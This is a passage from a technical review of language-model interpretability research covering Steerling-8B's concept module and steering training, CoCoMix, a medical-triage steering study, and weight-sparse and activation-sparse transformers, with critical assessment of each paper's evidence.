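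| 780 million | 18% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% |
| 3.2 billion | 7% |
| 5.7 billion | 5% |
| About 8 billion (Steerling-8B) | 4% |

The team expects the share to fall below 1% in the largest models, assuming the list of concepts stays the same length, but it also hopes to expand the list to millions. In Steerling-8B, each named concept needs 4,096 parameters to detect it and another 4,096 for its vector, so a million named concepts would need about 8.2 billion parameters, roughly as many as the rest of the model. The unknown channel's compressed format could reduce this number, perhaps with a similar loss in the share of the output that concepts explain.

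### Does the cost grow with scale?

To find out how much ability the module costs, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the module. For every compute budget, they trained four to six sizes and estimated the lowest loss that the budget could achieve. They also fitted a formula for a model with P parameters trained on D tokens:

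loss = L∞ + A/P^α + B/D^β

L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

| Family | Fall in loss per tenfold increase in compute | Estimated floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 13% | 1.86 (1.52–1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | 15% | 1.19 (0.49–1.59) |
| Diffusion | 11% | 2.66 (1.95–2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 15% | 1.94 (0.14–2.47) |

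The team concludes that interpretability carries a small performance penalty that stays fixed as models grow. The results give no sign of a growing penalty, since loss fell slightly faster with scale in the models with concepts than in ordinary ones. But the team attributes this partly to the smallest models with concepts, which perform unusually badly because the concept list takes up so much of them, so the advantage should fade as models grow. Taken literally, the lower loss floors would mean that models with concepts eventually overtake ordinary ones, but the intervals are far too wide to support that.

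The paper also says its runs cover three orders of magnitude of compute, but the largest budget it lists is only 17 times the smallest for ordinary models and 31 times the smallest for models with concepts. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets, and the paper reports no model of that size trained on the same data without the module. Any estimate of the module's penalty at 8 billion parameters is therefore an extrapolation.

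The formula predicted Steerling-8B's own loss fairly well. Fitted only to the small models with concepts, it predicted 2.61 nats (the unit when loss is computed with natural logarithms). The actual loss was 2.72, so the error was 0.11. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart would have given 2.25, an error of 0.47. A developer could use the formula's forecast to plan a training run, but at the rate loss fell in the small runs, making up 0.11 nats would take about 1.8 times the compute, and probably more at larger scale. A forecast with that margin of error could easily miss an increase in loss caused by the module.

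### Does interpretability improve with scale?

The team also fitted curves to its measures of interpretability and found that every measure improved with compute in both families with concepts. By contrast, Ismail and colleagues had found that the earlier design detected concepts about equally well at every size.

In Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), larger models were better at detecting concepts and at keeping the known and unknown channels distinct. More training data mainly improved the match between a concept's name and the words it promoted. A developer with a fixed budget has to compromise between the two, because a larger model leaves less compute for data.

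Predictions for Steerling-8B depended on which curve the team used. One used total compute alone, and the other treated model size and data separately.

| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concepts' share of the output | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between concept and name (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

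Guide Labs describes the independence loss as better than predicted. It was better than the first prediction but more than twice as high as the second, which came from the curve that fitted the small models more closely. The long-run limits are also uncertain. On the curve based on compute, the 90% interval for the best achievable match between concepts and names runs from 3.8 to the maximum of 5. The data therefore can't show whether a much larger model's concepts would be noticeably more accurate than Steerling-8B's or about the same.

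### Benchmark scores

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size. Compute is relative to Steerling-8B, and all scores are percentages.

| Model | Compute | Average | MMLU | ARC-C | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 46.4 | 52.3 | 70.3 | 75.9 | 64.2 | 44.4 | 8.0 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2× | 48.2 | 45.9 | 46.3 | 76.0 | 79.1 | 72.5 | 13.1 | 4.3 |
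| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 49.3 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 75.4 | 79.2 | 70.5 | 17.4 | 6.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 61.8 | 65.9 | 45.9 | 70.5 | 73.6 | 74.8 | 70.3 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 67.3 | 63.7 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 80.1 | 77.2 | 67.5 | 19.1 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 60.4 | 64.3 | 53.2 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 72.3 | 46.4 | 24.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16× | 60.0 | 65.4 | 53.1 | 79.1 | 80.6 | 77.3 | 48.7 | 16.0 |

The company says that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of these models on average. Steerling-8B's average score is 11% below the mean of the six models' averages, which is 57.8, so the claim roughly holds for the group. It does not hold for the four strongest models, which Steerling-8B trails by 14–23%. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, it scores 17–20 percentage points below all four and beats guessing by only about half as much as they do.

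The company also says that Steerling-8B beats models trained with comparable compute. Its average is higher than those of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but only because of the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH. On the other five tests it averages 61.8, compared with 64.0 for LLaMA2 and 64.3 for DeepSeek. LLaDA may be the fairest comparison because it is also a diffusion model and used about twice the compute. Its average is 10 points higher than Steerling-8B's. After both models were trained to follow instructions, LLaDA led 54.7 to 33.6 on a different set of six tests.

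These models differ in training data as well as compute, so the table can't show how much the concept module lowers scores. Steerling-8B's weak scores may be due more to its training mixture and to problems that surfaced during the full run than to the module. The table does show that a model with named concepts can be reasonably capable, but not that adding the concepts took away little capability.

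### Training on concepts from another model

Steerling-8B needed a library of concepts and labels for the whole corpus. Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, avoided both by taking concepts from an existing model. Their method, CoCoMix, starts with GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder that someone has already trained on it. A new model then trains as follows:

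1. GPT-2 reads the training text, and the autoencoder breaks its activations into features.
2. For each token, the program estimates how strongly each feature influences GPT-2's prediction of the next token, and selects the most influential ones.
3. The new model learns to predict which features the program selected, using its own activations at the same position.
4. A small layer compresses the predicted features into a single vector, which the program inserts after that token's activations. The remaining layers process both.

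The training loss adds the error in predicting the features to the usual loss:

L = L_text + λ × (1/K) Σ −log q(i)

Here K is the number of selected features, and q(i) is the probability the new model gives selected feature i. If K is 2 and the model gives the two features probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the added term is λ × (0.69 + 1.61) / 2 = 1.15λ.

In training runs of 200 billion tokens of web text, a 1.38-billion-parameter CoCoMix model matched an ordinary one with 21.5% fewer tokens, even though the concepts came from a model less than a tenth of its size. In shorter runs of 20 billion tokens, CoCoMix averaged 49.7% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 48.7% for ordinary training and 49.1% for distillation, which trains the new model to imitate GPT-2's output probabilities. In a model with 69 million parameters, CoCoMix gained only 0.2 points over ordinary training.

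CoCoMix uses 21.5% fewer tokens, but the inserted vectors increase the computation per token. An increase of about 27% would cancel the reduction in compute. Every layer after the insertion point processes twice as many vectors, so CoCoMix would have to insert them roughly three quarters of the way through the network, or later, to save any compute. Running GPT-2 over the text adds a little more computation.

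The evidence for steering is weaker than the evidence for token savings. Tack and colleagues report that they could guide the model's writing by changing the predicted features as it generated text, and they show continuations of prompts such as "The best platform for buying tickets is the". These examples show that the features can affect the output. Judging how well the method controls the model would require measuring how often it corrects the output and how often it disrupts it, and comparing it with steering an ordinary model of the same size.

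CoCoMix also offers weaker guarantees than Steerling-8B's module. The ordinary activations continue through the network alongside the inserted vectors, so later layers don't have to use the predicted features, and a logit cannot be divided exactly into contributions from each feature. The features come from GPT-2 and have no preassigned names, so someone still has to work out what each one means. That work could be reusable, because every model trained with the same autoencoder predicts features from the same numbered list. An overseer who identified a feature once would know where to look for it in all of them.

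## Training the model to respond to steering

Steerling-8B uses learned vectors for named concepts, such as banking, to predict words, so adding more of the banking vector should make it write about banking. Madsen and colleagues tested this kind of steering on a checkpoint, or saved copy, from late in pretraining. Steering brought out the target concepts, but it reduced fluency, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. Describing the concept in the prompt worked better overall than steering.

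### How the injection works

To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, a program scales the concept's vector K to length 1 and adds a multiple of it to the activations h:

e = K / ‖K‖

h ← h + γe

The program makes this addition at every position the model has yet to fill in, in every layer from a chosen one onward, so the additions accumulate before they reach the concept module. For the banking vector (2, 1) from the earlier example, e is (0.89, 0.45). At a strength γ of 2, a single addition moves activations of (2.5, 1.0) to about (4.3, 1.9).

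The same strength affects the output more for some concepts than for others. The team therefore chose a target τ for the largest increase in any token's logit and set each concept's strength to match:

γ = τ / (largest value of e · W over all tokens)

Suppose one unit of the banking direction raises the logit of its most affected token by 0.5, and one unit of the sarcasm direction raises the logit of its most affected token by 0.2. A target increase of 10 then gives strengths of 20 for banking and 50 for sarcasm.

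Suppressing a concept by subtracting its contribution lowers the logits of the tokens it promotes, but also raises those of the tokens it opposes. When the team subtracted a concept for academic publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. To avoid this, they pushed the activations away from the concept and, at the output, subtracted only from the logits of the tokens it promotes.

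### Steering compared with prompting

The team sampled 72 concepts and had the model write 128 tokens for each from a fixed prompt. Another language model rated the text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and, separately, for its quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

combined = 2 / (1/concept + 1/quality)

The harmonic mean penalises a method that does well on one rating and badly on the other. A concept score of 2 and a quality score of 0.2 give 0.36, although their ordinary average is 1.1.

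| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering expressed the concepts slightly more strongly than prompting did, but produced text of much lower quality. Steering lowered quality by only 0.136 relative to unsteered text. Most of the gap between steering and prompting arose because prompting improved the text, perhaps by giving the model a definite topic.

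The combined scores are calculated from averages over all concepts, so they can be too high for a method that expresses some concepts in poor text and writes fluently without expressing others. When the team scored each sample first and then averaged, steering scored 0.843 instead of 1.020.

### Why the concepts did not respond

Madsen and colleagues attribute both the loss of quality and the inactive concepts to the absence of injected concepts during pretraining. The intervention fails the validity condition in their own standard for explanations because it puts the model in states that its training did not cover. The inactive concepts were among the less frequent ones, so a shortage of examples may also have contributed.

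The concept module could make this worse because it uses separate parameters to detect banking and to store the vector that banking adds to the output. None of the pretraining losses requires the detector to activate when that vector is injected.

Ordinary models have a similar gap between detection and control. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compared detection directions with steering directions in three model families and found them 78–83 degrees apart. At 80 degrees, moving the activations 10 units along the steering direction raises the detector's reading by only about 1.7. The paper suggests that next-token training does not reward a model for connecting what it detects with how it should act. If so, training that does might narrow the gap.

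### The steering losses

Madsen and colleagues added such training to mid-training. Their pretraining labels applied to whole passages, but injection acts on individual tokens, so they built a dataset of about 400 million tokens in which each token has its own concept labels. In "The bank raised its rates on Monday", for example, the banking label might apply to "bank" and "rates" but not to "Monday".

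During a steering phase, the program injects a concept at the hidden tokens that carry its label and adds two losses. The "respond" loss trains the concept module to register the injected concept:

L_respond = −average of log k

Here k is the concept's activation after the injection. An activation of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, and an activation of 0.9 gives 0.11.

A concept can be active without affecting the text in the intended way, so the "express" loss trains the model to use words associated with it:

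L_express = −average of log P(T)

P(T) is the total probability the model gives to T, a list of tokens with high lift for the concept. Lift is a token's frequency in passages about the concept divided by its frequency in the whole corpus. If "mortgage" makes up 0.02% of tokens in banking passages and 0.001% of the corpus, its lift is 20. The loss is 1.20 when P(T) is 0.3 and falls to 0.22 when P(T) is 0.8.

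Training keeps the usual text-prediction loss so that the writing stays coherent, and switches off the concept, reconstruction and independence losses. The three active losses have equal weight. The "express" loss could still encourage the model to scatter keywords through its text. The test partly guards against this by instructing the judge to rate meaning instead of looking for particular words.

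Mid-training began with 100 ordinary steps, followed by four steering phases of 90 steps each, separated by ordinary training. Each phase was one pass through the dataset, and both losses had levelled off by the fourth. The phases covered about 1.6 billion tokens in total, or 1% of mid-training. The team ran them early so they would not interfere with the abilities the rest of the run was meant to build.

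### How much the steering phases helped

The full mid-training run added steering phases but also changed the data, the masking schedule and the concept module. To isolate the effect of the steering phases, the team compared two shorter runs of 10 billion tokens, one with the phases and one without.

| Model | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
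| Short mid-training, no steering phases | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Short mid-training, with steering phases | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Full mid-training, with steering phases | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Ordinary mid-training accounted for most of the rise in the concept score. The steering phases added only 0.036 to it but raised quality by 0.150, so they mainly helped the model write better while being steered. They had little effect on general ability, with scores on five benchmarks moving up or down by at most 1.6 percentage points.

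The comparison is encouraging but uses a single pair of runs and reports no margins of error. If scores for individual concepts have a standard deviation of 0.8, for instance, the standard error of an average over 72 concepts is about 0.09. Testing the same concepts on both models would reduce the uncertainty, but a gain of 0.036 could still easily be due to chance.

It is also unclear whether steering was the only difference between the runs. The paper describes the run without steering phases as its math-heavy recipe, but that run's reported benchmark scores match those of a variant that mixed real and synthetic web text. The steered run also used the token-level dataset. Training a model on that dataset with only the ordinary loss would show whether the injections and extra losses caused the gain.

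The team reports that the steered model activated the target concept after a single injection at strength 1. It does not report how many of the previously inactive concepts now responded, which an overseer would need to know before relying on any one of them.

After full mid-training, steering scored 1.148, still slightly below the 1.156 that prompting achieved on the pretrained model. Mid-training may have improved prompting too, but the team did not repeat the prompting test afterward. Quality was also lower than in the short steered run. This may be due to the full run's different data mixture rather than to steering, but the long stretch of ordinary training after the last steering phase could also have weakened the model's response to steering. Instruction tuning then left out the steering losses, and the paper gives no steering scores for the resulting assistant.

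Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, reports another test by Guide Labs, on the model it released in February 2026. The test covered 100 concepts, with 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371, for a combined score of 0.997. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table because the test used different concepts and prompts. It also did not compare steering with prompting.

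### Correcting errors in medical triage

Correcting a mistake is closer to what an overseer would want than writing about a requested topic, but it is harder to judge. Basu and colleagues tried to use steering to correct errors in medical triage, which means deciding which patients need urgent attention. They gave 400 short cases to Steerling-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Half were written by a doctor, and half were real messages from patient encounters. Doctors judged 144 of the cases hazardous. Steerling-8B flagged 51 of these (35%), and Qwen flagged 65 (45%).

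For each case, the team used the other cases to find the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between hazards Steerling-8B had caught and hazards it had missed. They then overwrote those activations with fixed values. For Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder and also tried steering along the average difference between activations for caught and missed hazards.

The Steerling-8B results cover only the doctor's vignettes.

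| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, selected concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Steerling-8B, selected concepts set to high but normal values | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, difference direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
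| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Qwen, difference direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Concept steering lost more correct detections than it gained, and the team found no significant difference between steering the selected concepts and steering random ones (p = 0.84). The team describes setting the selected concepts to 0 as its best configuration. If these concepts had represented danger, switching them off should have made the model miss more hazards, so the corrections are hard to attribute to what the concepts mean. Raising the activations didn't help either. At every strength tested, the losses equalled or outnumbered the corrections.

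A probe on Qwen, by contrast, separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues conclude that a model can contain the information needed to avoid an error even when an overseer has no reliable way to make the model use it.

### The checkpoint they tested

Basu and colleagues almost certainly used the mid-trained base model, not the pretrained checkpoint that had failed the first steering test. They cite the model that Guide Labs released on 23 February 2026, which was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, the combined total for pretraining and mid-training. Its training sources also included FLAN, a dataset in the mid-training mixture but not in the pretraining corpus.

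It is less certain whether that model had received steering training. The release announcement does not mention it. Madsen and colleagues published the technical report in June, after the triage study. The report describes steering phases as part of the full mid-training run, so the released model had received the training if it came from that run.

Even then, Basu and colleagues did not directly test whether steering training works, because they used a different kind of control from the one used in training. Steering training added concept vectors to the activations before they reached the concept module, whereas Basu and colleagues overwrote the module's own activations.

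### Problems with the triage study

The random-concept result raises a more basic doubt. The average activation across all cases and concepts was about 0.0001, so setting 20 random concepts to 0 should have changed almost nothing. Yet Steerling-8B then flagged only 38% of the hazards it had previously caught, and 31% of those it had previously missed, so its first answer barely predicted its second.

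Random variation between runs is the most likely explanation. The team generated the original answers at a temperature of 1, which lets chance affect the choice of words. They switched to deterministic generation when steering Qwen along directions but do not mention doing so for Steerling-8B. Running Steerling-8B twice without intervention would have measured the variation, but the team reports no such control. Without it, the 20% and 53% figures are weak evidence about the effect of concept steering.

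The scoring added more noise. A program counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase from a list, such as "call your doctor", so advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider" did not count. With a broader list, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73% and Steerling-8B's from 35% to 43%. The team argues that the narrow list affected steered and unsteered answers equally. But if steering replaced a listed phrase with an unlisted one that meant the same thing, the program would still count a lost detection, and the study reports the broader scores only for unsteered answers.

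The two models also differed in training, since Qwen had learned to follow instructions and Steerling-8B, a base model, had learned only to complete text. Steerling-8B flagged 35% of hazardous cases and 30% of harmless ones, so its answers barely distinguished the two. The team did not train a probe on Steerling-8B's activations, so the study can't show that it had relevant knowledge for steering to bring out.

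For Qwen, the probe's score probably overstates how well the model's internal representations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases. The doctor's vignettes contained 132 of the 144 hazards, so labeling every vignette hazardous and every real message harmless would give an AUROC of 0.83. The probe also reached 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, which suggests that vocabulary alone separated most cases.

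Qwen's best steering result has a similar weakness, because the team appears to have computed the difference direction from the same cases it then tried to correct. At strength 5, the difference direction gained a net 10 detections while a random direction lost 6, so the difference direction probably had some real effect. The team ran out of computing time before running the random control at strength 10.

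Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) offers some evidence that overwriting Steerling-8B's concepts can have a large effect on its output. On a sample of prompts about subjects such as weapons and self-harm, the company reduced the rate of harmful answers from 80% to 29%. One of its methods suppressed the concepts active in the harmful answer. The other copied the whole pattern of concept activations from the sentence "I cannot help with that". But copying a refusal into every answer would also make the model refuse harmless requests, and the company reports no disruption rate for those. The result therefore leaves open whether overwriting concepts can correct errors selectively.

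### When steering starts to work during pretraining

A concept may also fail to respond to steering because the model has not trained for long enough. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) studied successive checkpoints of Crystal, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model. They used pairs of short scenes, one meant to provoke a chosen emotion and the other a different emotion. They subtracted one scene's activations from the other's in each pair, then found the direction along which these differences varied most. Steering along that direction was meant to bring out the chosen emotion in the model's answers.

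Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect became much stronger. Before then, the model could already express anger when prompted. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and the results for them were still inconclusive at the end of training.

The team also steered the model towards correct answers on four sets of questions. Steering lowered accuracy in early checkpoints. The table shows when accuracy with steering first exceeded accuracy without it.

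| Questions | Share of training completed |
|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 65% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 90% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 98% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 99% |

Before a concept became steerable, its direction was mostly noise. For anger, the extracted direction had little relation to the model's activations until about 48% of training, but by 68% the two matched closely in the upper layers. Merullo and colleagues' results on factual relations would suggest that frequency in the training data might explain why some concepts took longer than others, but She and colleagues did not measure frequency.

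The exact percentages depend on the method. The team briefly trained each checkpoint on conversations before testing it, because the raw checkpoints rarely gave usable answers. ChatGPT then rated the emotion in each answer by comparing it with the fully trained model's answer, which counted as a 10, so answers resembling the final model's may have had an advantage. A second model, Amber, showed a similar pattern in its activations, but it was about the same size as Crystal.

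If other models behave similarly, a developer who tests steering halfway through pretraining could reject a design that would have worked by the end. Testing only a few well-represented concepts could lead a developer to accept a design in which rarer concepts still don't respond to steering when training finishes.

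## Making weights and activations sparse

Steerling-8B's concept module divides an output score among concepts, but the earlier layers that compute those concepts are as hard to follow as those in any other model. One reason is that each neuron has so many connections. The layers pass along a list of activations, whose positions researchers call channels. In a model with 2,048 channels, each neuron normally reads from and writes to all of them. Weight sparsity forces most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has few connections. Activation sparsity leaves the connections in place but lets only a few neurons be active for any one token.

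### How OpenAI trains weight-sparse models

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code written by versions of GPT-4. (This team is separate from the one that developed MeCo.) In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each training step works like this:

1. The optimiser updates every weight, including those currently at zero.
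2. In each weight matrix, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero.
3. The share it may keep starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training until it reaches the target.

Suppose a matrix has four weights, (0.9, −0.05, 0.4, 0.02), and training keeps only the two largest in magnitude. The matrix becomes (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0). If a single later update changes the second weight to −0.5, training keeps that weight and sets the 0.4 to zero. Training can therefore continue to revise which connections exist.

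The team also made some exceptions to strict sparsity. The program leaves each neuron at least four connections, because neurons with fewer tend to stop working. The model also has one full table, which adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token alone. The table is easy to read, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store common token pairs.

### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

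The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with either a single or double quotation mark. In another, it must work out whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines the code that should come next.

For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest circuit that can do it. The program gives every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. The program then trains the switches to minimise both the task loss and the number of active nodes, and freezes each switched-off node at its average activation over the training text. The target loss is 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The size of a circuit is the number of edges, or nonzero weights, between its nodes.

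Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without forced zeros) with a similar pretraining loss. Switching off only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task.

### The quote-closing circuit

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe completely. It relies on an attention head, which copies information between positions. Each earlier position supplies a key and a value. The head compares the keys with a query from the current position and copies the values from the positions whose keys match the query.

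1. In the first layer, one neuron is active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. The query at the last position is a constant, so the head always looks for the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value to the last position. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative value makes it close with a single one.

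The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges in total, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think this is few enough for someone to trace the circuit without choosing the task in advance. That would help overseers, who can't write a test for a behaviour they haven't thought of. However, some of the nodes also respond to other things in the training text, and analysing each circuit took a researcher about a day.

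By reading a second circuit, the team found a flaw in its algorithm and predicted a mistake the model would make. The circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. The team therefore expected the model to treat long nested lists as flat, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same error.

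This circuit was already harder to isolate. Its main channels have 283 edges, and the team left out further components with another 1,217.

### When a small circuit misrepresents the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on short stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two pronoun tasks. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less pronounced.

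Drori then tested whether the circuits show what the full model does. In one test, the pruning program had to find a circuit for a nonsensical task, answering "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. It found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Pruning can evidently assemble a mechanism from parts that the model uses for something else.

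Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the correct next word is "him", the pronoun that matches the first name's gender. Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced a circuit that got almost all of the same-gender prompts wrong.

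Drori set switched-off nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than OpenAI's method of freezing them at their averages but may have made the circuits less faithful. The results are evidence against the pruning program rather than against sparse training. They also make the 16-fold figure a weaker measure of observability, because a circuit can be small by leaving out part of the model's computation. A better measure for an overseer would be how well the circuit predicts the full model's answers on new kinds of input, as the bracket circuit did.

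### Sparsity, width and scale

Making the weights sparser while keeping the total number of parameters fixed shrinks the circuits but worsens the model's predictions. Widening the model by adding channels, with the number of nonzero weights unchanged, gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. Each neuron then has fewer connections, and training has more choice about where to put them.

Training on more text lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a developer can't simply train for longer to recover the lost ability.

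The researchers could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Even in their successful models, some concepts were spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They suggest that much wider models might fix this, but acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

### Why sparse weights are so expensive

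Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If that ratio held at the scale of Steerling-8B, training a weight-sparse model of equal ability would take at least 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

According to the paper's appendix, much of the problem comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. Its general-purpose units can handle scattered weights, but only at about 60 trillion operations per second. A program that skips the zeros therefore loses about 94% of the chip's speed. Skipping them can still be worthwhile when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero, but the team's training method was not suited to such programs. The block units support one regular pattern, with at least two zeros in every four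 weights, but that can at most double their speed.

Training is also hard to speed up because the program needs an update for every weight, including the zeros, to decide which ones to keep. Training is usually estimated to take 6 operations per parameter per token, and about 2 of those go to calculating these updates. Even if the other 4 took no time, training would be only three times as fast. The researchers think approximations could reduce this computation, but they expect sparse models to remain less efficient even on purpose-built chips, because the wiring for arbitrary connections takes up space that could otherwise hold arithmetic circuits.

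A hundredfold increase rules out weight sparsity for a commercial model, and chip designers resisted scan over a far smaller overhead. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that having to pretrain a new model is a drawback, but the team accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

### Bridges to an existing model

Bridges are meant to provide the explanations without replacing the dense model. The team trains a sparse model next to a finished dense one and connects the two with a bridge before every attention step and every neuron step. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that translates them back.

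Matching activations is not enough, because the sparse model could reach similar values by a different computation. Training therefore also runs hybrids of the two models:

L = L_text + L_match + L_dense→sparse + L_sparse→dense

L_match is the translation error in both directions. For the third term, the dense model runs its steps up to some point, a bridge translates its activations, and the sparse model runs the rest. The loss measures how far the resulting predictions are from the dense model's. The fourth term reverses the order of the models. A four-layer model has eight steps, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible mixtures of the two models, but the team trained only on those that switch models once.

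To test a bridge, the researchers changed one channel in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense one. For a string opened with a double quote, they set the "quote type" channel to its value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. On a second task, a similar edit made a colon more likely after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

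These two examples come from four-layer models and don't include correction or disruption rates. The sparse model also has to match the dense one's capability, so the compute problem remains. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting a bridged model to a narrow set of texts, such as those involving deception or refusal, so that the sparse model could be much less capable.

### Can people explain individual weights?

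A circuit describes what some weights do in one task, and the same weights may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short rule can describe when a weight matters across all kinds of training text. They sampled nonzero weights and treated each one as follows:

1. Set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
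2. Show those passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".
3. Restore the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't, and measure how much of the damage each repair undoes.

A rule's score is the smaller of two numbers: the share of the damage undone by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and 1 minus the share undone by restoring it everywhere else. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units, restoring it where the rule applies removes 9 of them, and restoring it everywhere else removes 2. The score is then 0.8, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.8, and passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of all tokens fails automatically.

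The last column in the table counts only weights whose rules reliably passed across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (code) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

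The paper's abstract gives a range of 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training text. The sparse model's rate is about six times the dense model's. Part of the difference may arise because single weights in a dense model have effects too small to distinguish from measurement noise, but that would still be a disadvantage for anyone working with individual weights.

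Under the stricter test, 85% of the nonzero weights in the better sparse model also lack a reliable rule. Some of them may have a clear role that the rules couldn't express, since nearly all the rules concerned one token or its immediate neighbours. Passing the test shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

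### Limiting how many neurons are active

Activation sparsity is older and costs less. SoLU, the formula that Elhage and colleagues used in 2022 to encourage one concept per neuron, multiplies each neuron's value by its share of an exponential total:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ)

This shrinks weak signals but doesn't remove them, so some concepts could remain hidden there.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) set all but the K most active neurons in a layer to exactly zero, so that information can't be hidden in the less active ones. Their main model, trained on children's stories, has five layers of 8,192 neurons each, with at most 8 per layer active for any token.

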